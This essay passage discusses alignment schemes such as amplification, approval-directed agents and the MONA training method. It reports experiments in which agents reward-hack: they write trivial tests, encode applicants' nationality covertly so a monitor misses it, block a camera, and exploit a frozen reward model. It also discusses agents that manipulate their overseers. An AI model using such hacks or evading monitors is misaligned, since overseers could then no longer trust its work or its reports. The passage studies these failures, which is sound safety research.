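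Christiano's position therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning contributes. He told Dai that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning. He told another critic that a tenfold slowdown would leave a project "almost totally doomed". If both judgements are right, pure imitation has little chance in a race. A developer that has no rivals, or has an agreement with its rivals, could reasonably choose pure imitation.

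### Would an exact copy be safe?

The other critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2018 he wrote that the interesting idea in amplification was exact imitation. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, but a system that seeks the person's approval may not be.

He illustrated the difference with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can easily check that the program solves the cubes, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. Training a system to write programs that solve the cubes therefore leaves room for hidden behavior. A perfect copy of an honest programmer would write a program without hidden behavior, just as the programmer would.

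But Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could build the copy. Imitating a Go master well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. Greater intelligence isn't enough, since a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate people exactly would probably have to be more capable than they are, so developers would need to control a dangerous system before they could start. If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy exactly like the original but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for human in conversation could differ from a person in any way that a human wouldn't notice.

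Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some view of the agent's reasoning could detect the hidden extras. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that this was impossible.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a tree of exact copies would be as trustworthy as its members. Suppose each copy works for one day and starts out knowing only arithmetic, and together they somehow invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If none of them understands the method, none can tell whether the tree is using it to help or to harm, and their good intentions don't affect the result. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures and doesn't appear just because agents work together. He conceded that well-meaning agents can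 carry out a harmful search without realising it. They disagreed about whether people can split hard thinking into small pieces without running such a search unknowingly, and Christiano hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle the question.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defended imitation against six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. One argument, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that ruthless planning may be simpler to learn than the limited, half-hearted planning that people do. A natural reply is that a ruthless planner would have acted quite differently from the people in the training data, so the data rule it out. Krueger has called that a very good argument, but he still worries that a neural network might discover planning in a sudden leap and learn its human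 limits only afterwards, with a dangerous period in between.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about systems that imitate humans. After the first round of amplification, the agent imitates a human who relies on earlier agents, so any safety it inherits depends on those agents too.

### One large step

If every round of distillation loses something, it may be better to have only one. A hundred rounds that each preserved 99% of what mattered would together preserve about 37%. A contributor to LessWrong argued that a sufficiently large group of imitated people, with unlimited time, could solve practically anything that repeated amplification could, and thought that imitations of the top 100 or 1,000 researchers in a field might be enough.

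Another contributor replied that nobody has imitations of that quality. The ones we could realistically get would be rough, and would behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for short periods. Much of the point of iteration is to improve on such imitations by having the current agent help produce better training data than it learned from. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* mentions one way to do this, combining agents that are right 80% of the time into a group that is right far more often. A majority vote among 11 such agents would be right almost 99% of the time if their errors were independent. Copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

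The single step also brings back the computation needed to run the full tree. Collecting 10,000 training answers from the six-level tree would require 10 billion answers at the bottom level alone. Six rounds of 10,000 answers each, with ten calls per answer, would take 600,000 calls. The first contributor recognised that training data would be expensive and suggested teaching a system to approximate large computations, much as a physicist ignores small, distant bodies when calculating gravity. That might work, but somebody would have to check the approximation, and its errors could be as hard to find as those that build up over many rounds.

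### What current practice suggests

Developers of today's leading language models first train them by imitation, to predict text that people wrote, and then by reinforcement learning, using scores from human raters, other models or automatic checks. Cohen and Hutter's defence applies only to the first stage, because the second pushes the model away from what people would have written and towards whatever scores well.

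*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) argues that amplification can't supply the approval such agents would need. A person on an ordinary day considers several plans every second, so a useful amount of AI work would involve billions or trillions of plans. Even if an overseer rated only one in a million, a trillion plans would require a million ratings. A learned model of the overseer would have to judge the rest, and it might be wrong where the real overseer would have been right. The overseer's knowledge is also a limit. If an agent working on nanotechnology considers a plan in terms that no human has heard of, a faithful model of a human can't judge whether the plan is good.

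The post concludes that agents built by iterated amplification would be too weak to matter much. One commenter objected that this argument might also rule out things AI has already done, since GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. But models of this kind owe much of their mathematical skill to reinforcement learning, so the example is better evidence for that method than for imitation. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how the model found it, whereas a legislature that builds the northern section of a railway first must wait years to learn whether the railway came in under budget.

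## Why not judge strategies by their results?

An overseer who judges strategies by their results never has to endorse one in advance, so the endorsement problem seems to go away. If the legislature is willing to wait for its railway, it can build the northern section first, add up the bills, and reward the agent if the project comes in under budget, perhaps without anyone understanding the schedule.

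Reinforcement learning normally judges strategies by their results. The people who trained AlphaGo Zero didn't have to know why a move was good, because the program played each game to the end and the rules determined who had won. This works in Go because the rules always identify the winner correctly and losing a practice game does no harm. The legislature's railway is different, because its accounts can be misleading and the legislature builds only one.

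In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said that developers can let a system make mistakes and keep retraining it on what happens, as long as the reward captures what people care about well enough and no single decision can do much damage. This doesn't work for a system that almost always behaves well but does something catastrophic once in a quadrillion decisions, because retraining it after the catastrophe is too late.

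### Rating an email

The measure itself can also fail. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI system that writes a user's emails. The user could rate each email on reading it, wait for their friend's reply and rate the whole thread, or look back after three years and judge how much the system's decisions had helped to build a lasting friendship.

A user who rates the email as soon as they read it has to predict its effect. A system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than the user which ones get a reply, so the user may give the better email a lower rating. Once the friend has replied, the user can judge the email about as well as the system can, because the user can see whether the friend understood it.

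Waiting longer gives the user more evidence, but it gives the system more chances to manipulate that evidence. Over three years, the system could flatter the friend, or quietly steer the user towards people who are easy to please. The user would then look back on a warm friendship and give a high rating.

Christiano's other example in that interview was an infrastructure bill, which even a thousand people would struggle to judge by reading. He split the job into writing a bill that scores well and predicting which bills are good. Developers can exceed human ability at writing by using more computing power. He found it unclear how they could exceed human ability at prediction, and they can't wait twenty years during training to see how a bill turns out.

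### Signing off on the particle accelerator

The engineers with the inscrutable particle accelerator must also choose between judging a design by its results and judging it beforehand. Christiano told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if they refuse every design they can't follow, they are "permanently foreclosing" a large space of things their AI could do.

Christiano said competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. But he then added that most people want nicer things next year whether or not they have rivals, so perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition.

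He told Filan that he is most frightened by a situation in which an AI system's outputs are especially likely both to make money and to lead to disaster, for reasons nobody understands. Each year, a company that uses them does better but runs some risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 1%, a catastrophe would be about 40% likely within fifty years, but someone judging by results would approve the outputs every year until it happened.

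### Rewarding only what the overseer foresees

Christiano's approval-directed agents, which he proposed in 2014, make the opposite trade-off. As in the game with Eva, Hugh is the human and Arthur is the agent. Hugh rates an action before he sees what it does, so he rewards it only if he can anticipate good consequences. Arthur's decisions are then limited by the less able of the two, because an action has to look good to both. In chess, Arthur might see a winning sacrifice but not play it if Hugh would see no point in the move even after thinking about it at length.

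In exchange, Arthur loses one reason to tamper with Hugh. Suppose that flattery would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that in any mood he rates an honest report 0.1 above flattery. An agent that maximizes its ratings will flatter him, because it gains 0.1 overall. Arthur uses the same expectation of Hugh's mood to evaluate both actions, so it finds the honest report ahead by 0.1. This protection is incomplete, because if Arthur expects to seize control of the ratings and reward itself for having done so, that expectation could be self-fulfilling.

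### How MONA trains an agent

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it. They compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplification and debate are meant to widen the spotlight, whereas MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it.

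The concern is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A single-step hack requires only one bad action that earns a high reward. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an agent disables a sensor and later exploits the false reading.

At step i, the agent is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. The two methods push it towards different choices:

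- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the aᵢ that maximises r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected value of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]
- MONA: the aᵢ that maximises rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. MONA drops all the later rewards. It instead adds rᴬ to the immediate reward rᴵ, where rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The estimate can come from a person, a model or an entire research project, but it can't be based on observing what the action led to.

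The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds promising. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the two methods, a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to fool the overseer about the action it is taking now.

### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and those scores carried one-tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

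Suppose the agent would pass every trivial test but only 70% of varied ones, and that both sets of tests are correct. Leaving out some minor penalties, either set earns 0.1 for the first step, and passing the tests then adds 1 for the trivial set or 0.7 for the varied set. The totals are 1.1 and 0.8, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, which are equal, so it doesn't push the agent towards either set.

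After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

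The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

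MONA agents scored roughly 0.4. Ordinary agents scored well above that and rarely triggered the monitor, because they had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, an ordinary agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Switching nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but barely changed the MONA agents' scores.

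If we judge strategies by their results, adding a monitor may not catch bad methods. Here, the monitor read the whole summary and still missed the code. At first, an untrained model could also pick up the slant in the summaries. Later, the ordinary agent became better than that model at reading its own summaries, so its two steps had begun to work together.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. An episode lasted at most fifty moves and ended early if the camera saw a box go in. The agent could push in both boxes if it blocked the camera first, which earned at least 1.5, more than it could earn from one box. An agent that optimised over many moves learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent with good approval pushed in one box as intended. When an agent already blocked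 the camera every time, training it with MONA stopped this.

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding random errors to its approval. With larger errors, the agent had to optimise over more moves to do the task well, which made hacking more likely. Even with large errors, the researchers could still find a horizon, or number of moves to optimise over, at which the agent did well without hacking. But a developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like would have to guess that horizon.

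I think these results are stronger evidence about bad incentives than about foresight. In the programming task, nothing rewarded the MONA agent for writing varied tests, so it presumably relied on habits the model already had. In the loan task, the researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, and the results hardly changed because the model tended not to mention nationality anyway. The grid task did test foresight, but the approval came from a policy that already solved the task.

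### What MONA gives up

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition. The loan agents gave up as much as 0.6 of a possible 1. This loss was intended, because the extra reward would have come from discrimination.

Giving up a good strategy because the overseer can't follow it is a real loss. The standard example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In the earlier toy model, MONA would produce the cautious developer's agent, which doesn't get X until the overseer can see why X is good.

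In all three environments used to test MONA, the extra reward that ordinary training found came from cheating, so MONA lost nothing that anybody wanted by avoiding it. The experiments show that MONA can avoid bad strategies that nobody detects, but they don't measure how many good ones it would miss on a task like scheduling a railway.

A MONA agent can do somewhat better than its overseer. If the overseer correctly predicts how well they would do from each point onwards, and training works perfectly, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. This is because the agent takes the step that would lead to the best result if the overseer took over afterwards, whereas an imitator only copies the overseer's step. The agent would be optimal if approval were perfect, but to give perfect approval the overseer would already have to know the value of every action.

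MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could read its tests and write a program that just returns the expected answers. Developers have to keep each step small enough to evaluate, and Farquhar and colleagues can't say how small that is for a very capable agent. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would rather developers improve their monitoring first.

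In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several signals, including an opening bid of 0.0001 to show that they valued an item highly, but they ended up competing as usual, just as they did under MONA. The researchers suspected that their training set-up was the cause. Even so, ordinary training doesn't find every hack that would increase reward.

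### Letting the results back in

A developer who finds MONA too restrictive might let the overseer see a few results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then based the approval on how that decision turned out. The hack came back, even though the agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy would respond to nationality.

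An overseer's options for judging an action range from safer to riskier. The safest is to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task themselves. Predicting how useful an action will be when the agent carries on, as the overseer did in the main experiments, gives the agent more freedom. It is riskier to consult a better predictor, such as a betting market on the outcome, and riskier still to simulate the outcome. An overseer who lets the task play out for real and rewards what happened has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

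The market relies on the same faulty measure, even though nobody has looked at a result, because traders are predicting the score. They might notice that a loan summary hides the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high score, and have no reason to mention the trick. The overseer would then approve the summary because well-informed people expected it to succeed.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued in 2020 that this sort of training is very demanding and adds little safety. The overseer has to predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use. He wrote that AlphaGo's developers would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before rewarding it.

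He also pointed out that any approval function has an equivalent reward function. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, define

- R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

Suppose an action has an approval of 8, the best action after it has an approval of 5, and γ is 0.9. The reward is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. An agent that looks ahead adds back the 4.5 it expects from the next state and values the action at 8, as the overseer did. Both kinds of training therefore favour the same behaviour, and if long-term planning helps an agent score well under one, it also helps under the other.

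Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to make the conversion. Approval already shows the agent which action deserves the credit, and with the converted reward the agent has to work that out again. His main defence of approval was that a small error in it probably can't make a catastrophe the best policy, because somebody would have to approve the steps towards the catastrophe. A small error in a reward can, because most simple rewards are easier to collect with more power.

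Ngo replied that an overseer who approves whatever should lead to more berries will also approve of the agent gaining the power to collect them. An overseer who would notice this and object could just as well withhold a reward. The MONA experiments favour Shah on this point. Both methods used the same supervision, which missed the hacks, but only the agents trained the ordinary way learned them. The experiments don't refute Ngo's formula, because the researchers gave the ordinary agents the same rewards as the MONA agents rather than converted rewards.

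Ngo's strongest argument was that predicting an agent's results could expose the overseer to manipulation. In Ngo's example, an agent is writing a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a prediction detailed enough to include the propaganda may sway the overseer. Ngo doubted that a prediction too vague to include it could guide an agent building a rocket, because the overseer must know months ahead which nuts and bolts to approve.

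I find this argument persuasive for tasks as intricate as the rocket. The MONA experiments don't test it, since their overseers had only simple things to check. The argument seems too strong for easier tasks. An analyst can judge that a cost table will be useful without imagining every sentence the agent will write about it.

In the same discussion, Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo answered that if a series of actions ended by deceiving the overseer, the overseer would then approve every action in it. The MONA paper agrees with Ngo on this point, since it rules out approval based on observed consequences.

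They agreed that training an agent on one step at a time doesn't make it think one step at a time. An agent that earns approval for actions with good long-term effects has a reason to think about the long term. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, also argues that short episodes can encourage long-term goals if developers use them to train long-term optimisation. MONA removes an incentive to cheat, but an agent could still develop the goal of cheating in some other way.

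By the end, Shah thought he and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can give approval without estimating consequences. He expected that they could if the overseer was more intelligent than the agent, and he looked to amplification and debate to keep it that way. That answers Ngo's worry about cost only if the overseer's understanding grows as fast as the agent's. Foresight therefore depends on help from amplification and debate, which the endorsement problem puts in doubt.

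### When experience counts as foresight

Wei Dai had assumed that Christiano's overseers, like Hugh, would reward only what they could foresee. Christiano replied that overseers sometimes expect an action to turn out well because similar actions have done so before. He thought this kind of reasoning too important to leave out, but conceded that with it the dangers of hindsight can appear even in approval-directed agents. This problem affects every scheme based on foresight.

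Dai described a person defending a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. They try many defences, and one happens to stop the detector from noticing attacks. The detector then shows no attacks, so they use that defence much more. No agent has set out to deceive them, and they choose each defence in advance for a seemingly sensible reason.

An analyst who approves the northern section of the railway because similar projects came in under budget is reasoning in the same way. The contractors on those projects may have kept construction costs down by leaving repairs for a later budget. The analyst would then be approving a way of hiding costs without seeing any results from this railway. But an analyst who ignores the record of similar projects has no grounds for approving the section.

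## Does it help to let each model judge the next?

Before approving the northern section of the railway, the analyst could ask somebody to find out what happened on the earlier projects, including whether the contractors had put off repairs. The best choice may be the model that developers trained just before the new agent. It is less capable than the new agent but more capable than the analyst, and the developers already have some reason to trust it. If it helps the analyst judge the new agent well, the new agent can help judge the one after that.

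Letting each model judge the next is the main answer that amplification and recursive reward modelling offer to the endorsement problem. Christiano described the aim as maintaining alignment as an "inductive invariant", a property that every step preserves, instead of trying to add it to an extremely powerful system at the end. The gap between the smartest system people trust and the one they are training then always stays small.

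### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that something holds for the first whole number, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. Let Xₙ be the agent after n rounds of training, and let Oₙ be the analyst working with copies of Xₙ. The argument needs four things:

- The start: O₀, the analyst with no useful help, is trustworthy.
- Small steps: Oₙ can tell good strategies from bad ones among those that training finds for Xₙ₊₁.
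- Distillation: if Oₙ is trustworthy and can judge Xₙ₊₁, then an Xₙ₊₁ that learns from Oₙ is trustworthy.
- Amplification: if Xₙ₊₁ is trustworthy, then so is Oₙ₊₁, the analyst working with copies of it.

If all four hold, every agent in the series is trustworthy, however capable it becomes.

Even the first trustworthy agent may be hard to build. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, guessed how Yudkowsky would respond to the idea of an inductive invariant. He expected Yudkowsky to say that a trustworthy AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody is likely to have the IQ-199 AI. On this view, even if the first trustworthy agent were not very smart, the algorithm that produced it would have to be a very powerful learner, which might develop harmful aims of its own.

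"Trustworthy" also has to cover more at each round. One critic of amplification on LessWrong gave the example of a spam filter, which is perfectly safe as long as it can only sort mail. Suppose X₃ summarises chapters of the infrastructure bill and X₄ will draft amendments. Even if X₄ is as reliable as X₃ at summarising, the induction needs it to be reliable at drafting, where it has options that X₃ never had.

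The endorsement problem arises with the second condition. A completely honest helper can still be unable to see why the northern section should come first. In the toy model of depth, the condition holds only if help extends the overseer's understanding at least as fast as training finds new strategies. Developers can't check this from test scores, because an agent that scores 1% higher than its predecessor may owe the whole improvement to one strategy that its predecessor can't understand.

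Even so, the induction makes the problem smaller, because the analyst only has to judge a system slightly beyond what they already trust, rather than one far beyond it.

### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, including the repeated shuffle and the shortest route. In the third puzzle, the agent sees 64 definitions. Each one either sets a variable to a number from 1 to 8 or defines it in terms of two earlier variables, and the agent must give the value of one variable. The fourth puzzle has 64 points in eight separate clusters. One point in each cluster has a label, and the agent must give the label of a given point's cluster.

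The fifth puzzle assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. The agent has to add up the values of all strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark can be either digit. The program that stands in for the human replaces the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, asks the agent for the sums over 00?1?? and 01?1??, and adds the two replies. When no question marks are left, the program looks up the value. Working through six question marks this way would take 64 lookups, whereas a trained agent answers at once.

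| Puzzle | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half | 7,000 |
| Definitions | Ask for the two earlier variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Clusters | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest route | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
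| Patterns | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

The agent learned from answers it had produced with H′, the model that predicts the overseer's decisions, while H′ learned from the program's recorded decisions. H′ had to keep learning because the agent's replies changed as the agent improved. The agent saw the whole puzzle, but H′ saw only the questions and replies.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a second set of agents on the correct answers. Both kinds of agent started with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones, because even the agents trained on the correct answers would otherwise have learned very slowly. The agents trained by amplification solved all five puzzles and needed at most modestly more training steps than the others. The researchers had hoped only for this, because amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers.

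The results show that an agent can learn from a teacher that depends on the agent itself, with no outside score to correct either of them, which could easily have failed. But the experiments don't test whether an overseer can endorse an unforeseen strategy, because the researchers wrote the method for splitting questions in advance and knew it was sound. For example, if the sums over 00?1?? and 01?1?? are right, adding them gives the right answer. The program never had to decide whether to approve a method that wasn't already written into it. The agents may well have found methods of their own, but nobody needed to endorse those either, because the researchers could compare the answers with the true ones.

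Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. To make this plausible, they sketch how somebody might compare two designs for a city's transit system, a task where developers would have to wait ten years to see how a design turned out. The person asks how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Each question leads to others, such as how much disruption construction will cause, or what interest the city will pay on its debt. The person also has to make value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later, and the agent is supposed to learn these along with the facts.

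The helpers could use a very similar list for the railway, with the cost of the northern section under one heading and its risks under another. But the schedule may work because of how contractors, lenders and councils respond to one another. No heading on the list covers that, so somebody would first have to think of asking about it.

### Is judging easier than doing?

In recursive reward modelling, the helpers assist the user in evaluating an agent's work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take the user too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can train the helpers with ordinary feedback.

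The paper uses a comparison from computer science to defend its premise that judging is easier than doing. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. In logical notation, the agent has to show that ∃x φ(x), meaning that some x has the property φ. The agent supplies x, and the user checks φ(x).

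Adding a helper allows harder questions, such as whether there is an x for which φ(x, y) holds for every y, written ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). For example, the agent might propose a bill, x, and the helper might reply with the most serious objection it can find, y. The user then only has to decide whether the bill survives that one objection. With k agents, the statement can have k alternating layers of quantifiers, which is enough to express almost everything mathematicians care about.

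But approving a bill is more like checking a claim that no trip exists than like checking a trip, and nobody knows a generally quick way to check such a claim. An analyst who approves the northern section is in effect accepting that nothing in the schedule will go badly wrong. The helper's failure to find an objection is good evidence of this only if the helper would have found one had it existed.

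Judging also becomes harder when an agent trains against the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an experiment with three Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and then trained a new agent to score well with it. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Users can correct such tricks by continuing to give feedback during training, but only if they notice them, and the analyst has no real score to check, as the Atari researchers did.

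OpenAI tried parts of this approach on text, using models much weaker than today's. In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. It summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. Its supervisors could judge the later stages from the earlier summaries without reading the book. The book summaries were generally sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

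In 2022, William Saunders, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The team also found signs that the models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into a critique.

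This gap matters for endorsement. A helper might correctly give the northern schedule a low score but be unable to tell the analyst why. If the analyst accepts the score, they are rejecting a strategy for reasons they don't understand. If the same helper gave a good schedule a high score, the analyst would be no closer to endorsing it.

### What people do with a helper

Even a good explanation helps only if the person who receives it uses it well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a "dependency trap", in which we want AI systems to help where human judgement is unreliable but need human judgement to know whether we can rely on them. They ran two studies with questions that most participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge.

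In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants guessed, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

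Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different from the others', but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of suggested questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and the others got 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would be useful to look up.

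After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants seem to have found evidence for some of the model's claims and taken it as support for the model's conclusion. Ten other people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

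An overseer can easily end up in the same position. The analyst knows that the agent recommends the northern section and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues warn that just guessing what a model would claim could bias an evaluator before the evaluation starts.

Bowman and colleagues had reported a better result in 2022, when people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Those who did well may have answered whatever they already knew and copied the model on everything else. That strategy would no longer help once the model knew everything they did.

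Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the induction, the helpers overtake the analyst after a few rounds, so every later round is a case where the AI is better.

Amplification assumes that a person with helpers does better than one helper alone, but in the first study, participants helped by a model did worse than the model alone. An agent trained to reproduce their answers would also have been worse than the model. These studies don't show that amplification fails, because they used old models and people with no special training, and nobody split the questions among several copies of the model.

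### Do small errors grow?

Whether the mistakes of one helper lead to larger mistakes in the next agent was an open question in 2018. A made-up formula shows what the answer depends on. Let eₙ be the share of judgements that are wrong in round n. Each round adds new errors, d, and multiplies the errors it inherits by c:

- eₙ₊₁ = c × eₙ + d

Suppose e₀ = 0 and d = 1%. If c is 0.5, each round removes half of the inherited errors, and the error rate never goes above 2%. If c is 1, the rate reaches 10% after ten rounds. If c is 1.5, almost half of all judgements are wrong after eight rounds.

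Splitting questions tends to increase c. In the shuffling puzzle, an answer about 32 or more shuffles depends on at least 16 answers about 2 or 3 shuffles. If each were independently right 99% of the time, all 16 would be right only about 85% of the time. The agents avoided this problem because the program could work out the smallest cases from lookups alone, so errors on those cases soon fell almost to zero. An analyst asking whether a contractor is reliable has nothing comparable to look up.

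*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests reducing c by combining the judgements of several agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Both methods depend on the agents making different mistakes. If every agent learned from the same records of railway projects, they may all have missed the same postponed repairs.

Some errors also survive because the overseer likes them. The critic who used the spam filter example imagines an overseer who runs many copies of the agent and stops as soon as one produces an appealing plan. Distillation then yields an agent that produces appealing plans quickly. After a few more rounds, the agent becomes extremely good at steering the overseer, although nobody intended this and no single round looked alarming. An overseer who screens for corrupted helpers has a similar problem, because the process will favour helpers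 that look honest. Adding more helpers of the same kind wouldn't reduce these errors.

### Good parts and a bad whole

Yudkowsky objected that no member of the tree of exact copies need understand what the tree is doing, and this applies equally to the amplification step in every round. He asks us to imagine good and moral people carrying out the steps of a computer program by hand. Their goodness has no effect on what the program does. Letting each of them refuse a step that seems wrong doesn't help, because the steps of a harmful program look just like those of a useful one.

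He argued that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole only under some further assumption, and he couldn't tell which one Christiano was relying on.

Christiano answered with a plan for building the whole system from weak agents that aren't searching for anything harmful. Developers combine these agents in ways that add ability without adding a harmful search, then repeat the process. This plan relies on a narrower assumption, but the overseer has to make it true in every round. For example, an analyst who asks a thousand copies of an agent for schedules and picks the most attractive one has built a search for attractive schedules, perhaps without realizing it. Yudkowsky expected that a search optimized to please people would learn to manipulate them if it were much smarter than they were.

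His other example was a network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs. Suppose developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 passes, run it for longer from there, and repeat. If the original network would stop improving at some point, however long it ran, the whole series stops improving there too, because the training uses no outside information about which moves win. AlphaGo Zero could get that information from the rules of the game, but amplification has only the opinion that the people involved would eventually reach.

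Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. If he is right, an honest chain can still reach a strategy that takes centuries of thought to appreciate. It couldn't reach a strategy whose merits no amount of human thought would reveal, and an overseer could accept such a strategy only on its results.

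### What gets lost in small pieces

Wei Dai doubted that the people in the chain would still have the judgement that made them worth trusting. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he starts from the example of a translator. Good translators can't access much of what they know by introspection, or write it down. They can use this knowledge when they read a whole sentence in context, but they can't use most of it when they receive the sentence in fragments.

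Amplification splits a task into fragments for two reasons. Some material, such as a 900-page bill, is too long for anyone to take in during the time they have. Short, simple questions are also safer, because they leave less room for something that would mislead or manipulate the person answering.

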